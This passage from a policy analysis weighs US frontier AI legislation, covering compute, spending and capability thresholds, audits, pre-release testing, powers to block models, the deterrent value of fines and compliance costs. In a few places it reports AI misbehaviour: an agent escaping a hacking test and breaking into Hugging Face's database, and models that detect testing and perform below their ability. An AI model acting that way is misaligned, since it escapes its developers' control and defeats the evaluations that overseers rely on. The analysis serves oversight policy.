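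*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the computation used to run it, since developers can trade that off against training computation. This is sensible for measuring performance, but a legal threshold that added up all use would mostly measure a model's popularity. The example model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to generate a token. An attacker who had it generate a billion tokens for one attack would use 4 × 10²⁰ operations, a 250,000th of the American threshold. A popular service that generated a trillion harmless tokens a day would use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is above the threshold.

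It would be better to test each model with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford. OpenAI's agent had a large computing budget when it broke into Hugging Face in July, and a test with a small budget might have made the same models look much safer.

### Regulating the developer rather than the model

Many of these problems come from treating a model as a fixed product. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A company changes more slowly than its models, and its spending is already recorded in its accounts. Much of the danger also comes from how a company works. Secure test environments and protection against theft matter for every model a company has, including prototypes it doesn't plan to release. The agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on several models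 at once, so checking whether each one had crossed a threshold would have made little sense.

The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach, because many of its duties for large developers still concern individual "frontier models". If a very large developer distilled its best model into a small one below 10²⁶ operations, it might not have to publish a report on the small model. A law aimed at developers could cover all of a large developer's models that have dangerous abilities.

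The bill's revenue and spending tests also leave a gap. A lab that had spent $3 billion on AI in three years but earned only $20 million would have spent three times the threshold for the "large" tier but would fail the tier's $50 million revenue test, so it would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or registration. If it had trained a frontier model, it would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it released the model. If it used the model only internally, it would only have to report the incidents.

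Parshall's example of a rich company with little or no revenue is Safe Superintelligence, which he says was worth $32 billion when it had published only about 320 words on its website. He credits the FRONTIER Act with improving on the June draft, which applied a revenue test even to the basic duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this test departed from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the July bill, any developer that passes the compute threshold has the basic duties from the start, whatever its revenue.

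King would put a company in the top tier if it met either the revenue test or the spending test. That would close the remaining gap by covering a lab that spends heavily before it has customers, but it could also cover a bank with large revenues that had only fine-tuned someone else's frontier model. Using spending alone would be simpler, and a company that can spend $3 billion on AI can afford an audit, whether the money came from customers or investors.

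Spending thresholds still miss a company that develops a dangerous capability cheaply. DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost was $5.6 million, far below the bill's $1 billion threshold. The three agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But a company that distills another developer's model may still spend little, because that developer paid for most of the research. Regulating developers works better against companies at the frontier than against those that follow them.

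### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so no reasonable compute threshold would catch the change on its own.

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about who is responsible for a frontier model after someone else modifies it. The computation it counts toward a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies. On a broad reading, a graduate student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would become a frontier developer, with a duty to report incidents to the Commerce Department. On a narrow reading, only the company that trained the original has duties. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as a new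 provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That rule would exempt the student. It would also exempt criminals who made small modifications, but they would ignore a reporting duty anyway.

The law can do the most before the original developer publishes a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act helps at this stage because it treats a release of weights as a possible "substantial modification" of the model. If the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish the results in a report, even if customers could already use the model online. After the release, an emergency order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it generally wouldn't bind others who already had one.

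American officials can't inspect a Chinese developer's data centres to count operations or audit its books to check its spending, so they would depend on what it chose to publish. But if its model is open-weight, they can download it and measure what it can do. King notes that CAISI already works on methods for comparing American and foreign models. Measured capability is therefore the most useful threshold for foreign open-weight models, though officials could do less with the result. They could warn power companies and, if Congress gave them the power, tell American cloud services to stop offering the model, but they couldn't recall it.

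This weakens the case for a targeted law more if the best foreign and open-weight models are close behind the models the law covers. If they are a year behind, restricting a dangerous American model gives defenders up to a year to prepare. With a gap of only two months, the law does much less against misuse, though it is still worth having to prevent accidents in American laboratories.

### What a capability threshold would need

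King proposes that a model also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any benchmark chosen by the Commerce Department. This would cover efficiently trained or distilled models, however little they cost. The NSA's classified benchmark is an existing American example, but it measures only hacking ability, and companies take part voluntarily.

The first practical difficulty is deciding which models to test, because nobody knows a model's score beforehand. Computation and spending can guide that choice. Congress could require a test for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁵ operations, and reserve the heavier duties for those the test shows to be dangerous. A low compute threshold is much easier to justify when crossing it leads only to a test. The threshold would still miss a student model like the one above, so officials would also need the power to order a test when they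 had good reason to suspect that a smaller model was dangerous.

The test would have to measure a model at its strongest, with its refusals turned off, tools and plenty of computing power available, and skilled people trying to draw out its full abilities. Companies normally want high scores on benchmarks, but a low score on this test would save them money, so the tester should be independent and have access to a version of the model without safeguards. Since some models can detect when they are being tested, testers also need to look for signs that a model is performing below its ability.

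A high score must also correspond to real danger. In biology, novices with models did far better on computer-based problems, but the laboratory trial found no clear improvement in completing the core tasks. A threshold based only on written questions might therefore cover models that add little to what an amateur can do. Regulators would need to compare benchmark results with practical trials periodically and adjust the passing score. They would also need to retest models after further training or when developers give them powerful new tools.

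Officials could publish the abilities that bring a model under the law while keeping the test questions secret. A developer would then know what the law covers but couldn't train its model to fail particular questions. The developer should also see its model's results and be able to ask for a second test, since a borderline score may be partly due to chance.

Designation by an agency is best kept for models that the tests miss, such as one that looks harmless until somebody combines it with a new tool. The dispute with Anthropic in June is a good reason to require written criteria, a published explanation and a right of appeal. An agency that could designate any model for any reason could use that power against a company it disliked.

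All this takes expert staff, and the FRONTIER Act provides little for them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the under secretary's post in its definitions section, without authorizing a budget or giving the office special authority to pay technical experts more. Such an office could check whether a company had reported more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would struggle to find out whether a model just below that threshold could break into a power station's computer systems.

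## How strict must a targeted rule be?

Once a developer meets the threshold, the law must specify what that developer has to do. The mildest rule requires a published plan, and the strictest forbids a release until an official approves it.

| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** | A company keeps its plans secret | The plan is weak, or the company ignores it |
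| **Pass an audit of compliance** | A company ignores its own plan | The company faithfully follows a weak plan |
| **Meet government standards** | A company sets itself an easy target | A danger appears that the standards don't cover |
| **Submit to testing before release** | Officials learn of a dangerous ability after attackers do | The company releases the model anyway |
| **Obtain permission to release** | A company releases a model that failed its tests | The tests were wrong, or the harm comes before release |

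A stricter rule does not protect better against every danger. For example, an AI agent might escape from a company's laboratory during hacking tests. If the company's framework promises only to "consider" cutting those tests off from the internet, an auditor would have to pass the company even if it considered the idea and rejected it. A government standard could require the isolation. Requiring government testing and permission would be stricter still, but it would come too late to prevent the escape, because officials would examine the finished model months afterwards.

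### Promises that companies write for themselves

California, New York and Illinois have enacted the mildest kind of rule. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes their laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would add audits for large developers.

ARI, Brad Carson's advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate to the risks. This seems right about the state laws but too sweeping about the proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate, although the companies might not have to act on their advice. Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal went further by letting the government block a model if outside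 assessors found its risks unacceptable.

As evidence, ARI states that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. It gives no examples there, but some are public:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, with its safety information, about three weeks later. It had promised in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, but it called this release experimental.
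- Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that the Center for AI Safety cited in November in a statement calling the company unsafe.

Google's lapse was in timing, and a legal deadline with a fine would probably have prevented it. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises, which they were free to do, so an auditor comparing their conduct with their frameworks would have found nothing wrong. Only a standard that the companies couldn't rewrite would have made a difference.

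Both changes have a reasonable defence. A company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead, and a framework written for the models of 2023 needs revision anyway. But the worry about rivals is also a good argument for a law, because it largely disappears if the same rule binds all of them. The evidence is still limited, because there are only three cases, nobody has tied any of them to a particular harm, and ARI does not weigh them against the commitments that companies kept or strengthened.

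### Standards that the government sets

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes an alternative that would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). For each, the company would explain how it tests for the risk, which result triggers a response, and when it tells the authorities.

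A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them periodically. Examiners would check that each company follows its framework and that the framework meets the standards. Government staff would do all of this work at first. Private verifiers might later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would still judge whether the frameworks are adequate. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each subject and the government would assign a second, so a company could not escape scrutiny by hiring a lenient verifier.

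To track the speed-up in AI research, ARI also proposes that companies report every quarter on measures such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of results that a human checks. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would regularly get the kind of figures that METR could obtain only by invitation, but most filings would be confidential, so outside researchers would gain little.

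In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would bring in a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act, which allows a provisional order to last 45 days.

Another part of the blueprint undercuts that protection. ARI wants a company to halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. An examiner could then stop a model just by disagreeing with its developer, with no 72-hour limit and no judge. In practice that would be a permission system, and probably a worse one than Congress would design deliberately. The standards would also be hard to loosen. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but could never accept a smaller margin of safety than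 before. If the first margin turned out to be needlessly wide, companies might have to wait for the whole system to expire, which ARI proposes should happen nine years after enactment.

Government standards have broad support among advocacy groups. On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter does not specify what a standard should contain, and many of these groups might disagree about that.

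A duty of care would avoid the need to write detailed standards in advance. Senate negotiators led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed one in September that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

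A standard can require in advance that a company run its hacking tests without an internet connection. With a duty of care, officials or judges decide afterwards whether it was reasonable to leave the connection open. The duty does not go out of date, and it covers dangers that nobody listed. But companies will not know what "reasonable" means until the first few disputes have been decided, and it would be better not to wait for those disputes when the risks are catastrophic.

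### Testing before release

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Virginia Democrat Mark Warner introduced on July 21, would require providers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. That access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, lists no cosponsors.

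The agency would respond with voluntary security guidance. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the bill does not require developers to get government approval before release or to fix the problems officials find. A company could learn on day 20 that its model helps people attack power stations and release it on day 21. Officials could still use the three weeks to warn the power companies, so the access has some value even when the developer ignores the advice.

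Two features of the bill need more thought. First, it has no compute threshold or minimum company size. It would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk, as judged by tests that a new board would develop. A small company might not realise that its model qualifies. Second, the bill would put copies of the most dangerous models' weights at the NSA. The NSA probably guards secrets better than most AI companies do, but spies could reach several companies' models by getting into that one agency.

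Other proposals differ mainly in how much time they give officials. Trump's June order allows up to 30 days of voluntary access. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the government 45 days, but opponents blocked it in September. The government's extra tests of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, while METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how AI had changed the company's research. Three weeks may therefore be enough to measure a model's hacking ability, but not to examine how its developer works.

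The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, Biometric Update reports. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

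More proposals arrived in the autumn. The American AI Security Act, dated September 18 in Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), also contains mandatory requirements. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act. A separate bill of the same name, from Senator Warner's office (2026), deals with AI-generated sexual images.

### Power to block a model

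The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, came closest to a permission system. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it with four colleagues in December 2024, and it expired with that Congress about two weeks later. A new office in the Commerce Department would have run it as follows:

1. The office designs a test of whether a model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The baseline is what a person could do without a covered frontier model.
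2. The developer runs the test, then notifies the office that it wants to release the model and sends the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If it finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks, it may prohibit the release, and it must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review and can appeal to the commerce secretary. Each may take 90 days.

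A company that lost its first review, tried again and then appealed could wait about nine months. But the bill creates a veto rather than a licence. It bans the release of models the office has prohibited, and it doesn't expressly require developers to wait during a review. The secretary could have added that requirement by regulation.

The baseline is a good idea because it measures what a model adds rather than what information it contains. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them, so those models might well have passed the biological part of such a test. The bill's larger weakness is its scope. The office could not have required tests for loss of control, and the review applied only to models leaving the developer's custody. It would have covered neither the prototype in OpenAI's July accident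 nor the danger it posed.

The Senate negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. As of mid-September, they had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

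Some developers have asked for federal rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines it provision by provision. Amodei's proposal is more striking because it would let the government stop the products of his own company, Anthropic. But a mandate may also favour Anthropic, which already pays for extensive testing, because it would cost its rivals more. Government approval could also help companies defend themselves in court after an accident. ARI would prevent this by giving companies that comply no immunity from lawsuits, which seems wise whichever rule Congress chooses.

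The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered AI system to be able to shut it down. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

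The bill applies only after an incident, so it would not help if testers found a grave danger before anyone had been hurt. It also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agent broke out of a hacking test in July, and the company could argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode. The secretary would presumably reply that breaking into Hugging Face's database was not part of the test. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

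### Would the fines deter anyone?

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year for each violation. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so a year of fines for one violation would equal about 0.4% of that revenue. The table uses a single company with revenue of $50 billion.

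| Bill | Violation | Fine per day | Over a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warner's bill** | Denying the NSA early access | At least $100,000 | $36.5 million | 0.07% |
| **S. 5616** | Any violation | Up to $1 million | $365 million | 0.7% |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Most violations | Up to $1 million | $365 million | 0.7% |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Most violations | Up to $2 million | $730 million | 1.5% |
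| **FRONTIER Act** | Breaking an emergency order | Up to $10 million | $3.65 billion | 7.3% |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Breaking a shutdown order | Up to $20 million | $7.3 billion | 14.6% |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how it compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would raise this company's revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year, which is $6.8 million a day. If the company released the model without a required test and paid a fine of $1 million a day, it would still take in $5.8 million a day more than if it had waited, before the cost of running the model. If it had only a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $13.7 million a day to cancel out the extra revenue. Profit would be smaller than revenue, so these figures overstate the gain, but a fine of $1 million a day still looks too small to deter the company.

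Another problem with Warner's bill is that it gives a company seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before the attorney general can act. A company could therefore release a model early, wait for the notice, comply and pay nothing. The embarrassment of withdrawing a popular product may be enough to deter a large firm. But if the model is open-weight, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

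Several things could deter a company more than a daily fine:

- **Prison.** S. 5616 allowed up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model, a penalty that an executive can't pass on to shareholders.
- **Losing the product.** A suspended model earns nothing, so in the example a shutdown would cost $6.8 million a day in addition to any fine.
- **Lawsuits.** Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people whom AI has harmed to sue developers.

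Congress could also tie fines to revenue, as the European Union does. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for this company and would rise with its revenue. A high minimum fine is a cruder fix. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and officials might hesitate to impose that much for a late form.

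### The case against permission

If fines are weak, governments could require official approval before every release. The best argument against this is that the tests are not yet good enough to determine whether a model should be released, especially when some models can detect that they are being tested.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. On average it would flag 0.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year, so about five of every six models that officials blocked would be safe. The dangerous model would also have a one in five chance of passing and receiving the government's approval. The test would do much less harm if officials examined flagged models more closely instead of blocking them. A supporter of requiring permission could fairly argue that stopping one catastrophe justifies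 four needless delays, but that depends on how long the delays last and how bad the catastrophe would be.

Officials also have an incentive to be too strict. If an official approves a model that later helps someone kill thousands of people, there will be hearings and the official's career will end. If the official holds back a model that would have sped up the search for a drug, the patients who die without it won't know that the decision affected them. Critics have long made this complaint about the Food and Drug Administration. In 1962, President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, a medal for keeping thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Kelsey deserved it, but reviewers don't get similar recognition for approving a good drug six months early.

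In AI, officials would also face pressure to allow releases. Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. An official who blocked a leading American model might have to explain that to the White House. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, and that could change with each president. Congress could reduce both by requiring officials to give written reasons that estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and by letting a release go ahead if officials miss their deadline.

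A permission system should be compared, though, with current practice, in which companies are not entirely free to decide what they release. ARI complains that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" is a strong word for the two cases in June, but Trump boasted in September of the government's "tremendous" existing power over the companies. If officials are going to block models anyway, a statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would protect developers better than the present arrangement.

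Congress doesn't have to apply one rule to every release. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, compulsory testing and a fast emergency order may be enough, because a mistake is largely reversible. Anthropic switched off both of its models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. The argument for requiring permission before release is much stronger for open weights, because nobody can recall them. But that requirement would most burden developers who share their work openly, and it would not stop a foreign company from publishing a comparable model.

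## What do the rules cost innovation?

Regulation adds expenses that show up in a company's accounts, such as salaries and auditors' fees. It also creates burdens that are harder to see, as when customers wait for a model while officials test it, researchers drop a project that would bring them under a regulator, or a rival abroad catches up. Who bears these burdens depends largely on how broad the rule is.

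| Cost | Targeted rule | Sectoral rule | Comprehensive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and audits** | A few developers with very large budgets | Suppliers and users of AI in one field, such as hospitals | Thousands of firms, many of them small |
| **Delayed releases** | Frontier developers and everyone waiting for their models | Customers in that field, such as patients | Anyone waiting for a product in a regulated class |
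| **Research not attempted** | Projects in a few laboratories, and users of open-weight models that stay closed | Products that firms decide not to build for that field | Experiments by small firms that can't tell whether the law covers them |
| **Advantage to incumbents** | Challengers that have just grown large enough to be covered | Newcomers without the field's compliance experience | Small firms in general |
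| **Ground lost to China** | The whole country, if delays at the frontier cost it a lasting lead | Mainly the regulated field, which adopts AI more slowly | The frontier and the wider economy |

The state frontier laws show that a targeted rule can apply to only a few firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers, and New York's also exempts academic research at accredited universities. A start-up is unlikely to cross the compute threshold by accident, since *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. But a start-up that builds on another company's frontier model may still pay a little more for it or get it later.

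### Estimates of compliance costs

The closest official estimate of what a targeted federal rule would cost is for the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department expected its proposed version to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, which is about two months of one person's time. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per firm. Even the top of that range is about 0.02% of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. But the proposed rule required only reports, and an audit or a safety standard would cost much more.

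California's draft privacy rules, which covered up to 52,326 businesses, provide a benchmark for the cost of broad rules. After talking to industry, economists working for the state estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Telling people about automated decisions and letting them opt out would take programmers another 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810. Including cybersecurity audits and other changes, the economists estimated a total cost of about $3.4 billion in the first year.

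Rinehart reasonably objects that these figures are too low, partly because many small firms would have to hire consultants at two to four times the official wages. But Rinehart's own estimates add little to the official ones, because they come from asking chatbots to play compliance officers, and chatbots have no access to companies' accounts. For the federal reporting rule, three chatbots gave answers ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours. *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

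The best-known estimate of what it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act comes from a 2021 study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS for the European Commission. It put the annual cost at about €29,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17%. A firm without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at firms that had not already taken any of the required precautions. Both estimates predate the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so they do not cover the part that most resembles the FRONTIER Act.

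### A worked budget

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests of $1 billion and $10 billion work out to an average of $333 million and $3.33 billion a year. The table compares two companies that barely meet those tests with a hiring-software start-up subject to California's draft rules.

The budgets for the two developers are assumptions because audits of this kind are too new to have a known market price. For the start-up, the hours and official wages come from California's economists, and the consultants' rates come from Rinehart. Its annual spending of $2 million is also an assumption.

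| | Large developer | Very large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual spending** | $333 million | $3.33 billion | $2 million |
| **Compliance audit** | $1 million | $2 million | None |
| **Independent verification organization (IVO)** | None | $10 million | None |
| **Compliance staff, at $400,000 each** | $4 million | $18 million | Included in total |
| **Extra testing** | $5 million | $20 million | None |
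| **Total** | $10 million | $50 million | $40,000 in-house, or $160,000 with consultants |
| **Share of spending** | 3% | 1.5% | 2%, or 8% with consultants |

The start-up's cost is tiny in dollars but may be the largest relative to budget. The figure excludes any cybersecurity audit the start-up might need. In later years, its costs should fall to between 15% and 30% of the first-year level. It would pay nothing directly under the FRONTIER Act.

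If the assumed compliance budgets are five times too low, the large developer would spend 15% of its AI budget on compliance and the very large one 7.5%. The assumed compliance budgets may also be too high, since leading companies already do some of this testing and only the extra work counts as a cost of the law.

The company most at risk is a challenger that has just entered the "large" tier. It might have revenue of only $17 million a year, so $10 million in compliance costs would take up most of its revenue and investors would have to cover them. Under the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that qualifies after the law's first year would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, while incumbents would have had a year. Congress could reduce this advantage simply by giving newcomers the same time.

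At $50 million each, the five or so companies in the top tier would spend about $250 million a year. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) puts this year's threshold for a costly federal mandate on private firms at $214 million, but it has apparently not published an estimate for the FRONTIER Act. On the assumed figures, the top tier's duties would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 billion incident every four years, even without counting lives saved, but nobody knows whether they would prevent that many.

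### Delays and abandoned research

Waiting can cost a frontier developer much more than an audit. In the earlier example of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a new model would bring in $6.8 million a day. If the early access required by Warner's bill delayed that model by the full three weeks, the company would forgo about $144 million in revenue. A 90-day review would cost it $616 million in revenue. Users would also go without the model during that time, when it could have helped them with tasks such as finding flaws in their software.

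These are upper limits because government tests can run alongside the company's own. A developer that normally spends a month on final checks might lose no time under a 21-day rule. Congress could therefore save the industry more by letting tests overlap and holding officials to deadlines than by shortening the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this delay because companies would not need approval before release.

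Research that nobody attempts because of the rules is the hardest loss to measure, since an abandoned idea leaves no record. A developer might keep a model's weights private to avoid a new risk assessment, and academics then could not study the model. A badly drafted rule could even discourage safety research by treating an alarming test result as an incident. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by excluding deception that a test was designed to provoke.

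### Evidence from European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some of the best evidence on how a broad technology law affects innovation. Researchers could compare the same markets before and after that date, or European firms with American ones.

- **Investment.** Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding in the EU and the United States. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%.
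- **New products.** Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the apps left the market and that the number of new apps fell by half.
- **Competition.** Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors, and concentration among those suppliers had risen by 17%.

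These large effects are good reason to worry about a broad AI law. The investment study covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. None of the three studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

The results apply poorly to a law covering a handful of frontier developers. Many of the lost apps probably earned so little that a small legal cost made them not worth keeping, whereas a company that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI won't close because it has to pay $50 million. The finding about competition is more relevant, because customers may choose the supplier they think most likely to comply. Business customers could similarly prefer OpenAI or Google to a newcomer that has never been audited.

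### What older security rules did to small firms

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, looked for lessons in American rules that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government data. It combined these case studies with 17 interviews and a review of existing research, and found that small firms often struggled. Many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, said the rules for handling classified information and for defence contractors' cybersecurity made it hard to enter the market, and some gave up defence work.

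Flexible rules, which set a goal and let each firm choose its methods, suit firms with good security teams. But someone has to assess the risks and write the plan, which smaller health care providers found difficult under the federal health privacy law. Detailed instructions were easier to follow, although several of the experts RAND interviewed found them too rigid, and one warned that firms may follow them without thinking about security.

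FedRAMP's approvals of cloud services show how a shortage of reviewers can hold up new products. As more companies applied, approvals fell behind, and some agencies used unapproved services instead. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act if too few IVOs get licences.

The lessons about small firms apply to frontier AI only if the law covers small developers. The few large developers have their own security teams, and Mitch and colleagues note that a regulator could work closely with each of them. But the government-run system that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI is much broader than the FRONTIER Act. Even developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold, would have to register their models and meet basic security standards. Small AI developers would then face the same problem that RAND found for small firms elsewhere.

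RAND rates government-enforced standards as the best approach for security but the most burdensome for industry, and self-regulation as the lowest on both security and burden. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues say they lacked the data to determine which approach produced the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

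### Would regulation lose the race with China?

Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, breaks this argument into three premises and disputes all of them:

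1. A lead that comes from moving fast will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than weak oversight takes away.

Some expect a lead in AI to last because data centres are expensive, the United States controls chip exports, and customers are reluctant to switch from products they already use. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that skills and methods spread quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

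That evidence is almost two years old, and users' votes are weak evidence about hacking or weapons. The other side also has a better argument than it had in 2025, because METR has measured an acceleration at Anthropic, and a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. But the lead would have to grow faster than rivals could close it through distillation and theft.

Abiri concludes that a lead of a few months isn't worth giving up safety for. But a short lead also leaves less room for slow regulation. If American companies are four months ahead, a nine-month review could erase that lead, while a three-week test would use up less than a fifth of it.

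**Do rules slow developers enough to matter?** In the worked budget, a very large developer spends 1.5% of its AI budget on compliance. If all of that came out of its computing power, which would otherwise triple every year, it would reach any given level of computing power about five days late. The large developer, which spends 3%, would be about ten days late. This calculation ignores the time of scarce experts, but it suggests that reports and audits would affect the race much less than a long wait for permission.

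Chinese developers face regulation too, despite claims that they don't. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Abiri cites a report that this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, but also says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules are partly about political content, so they are a poor guide to how much an American safety law would hold back innovation.

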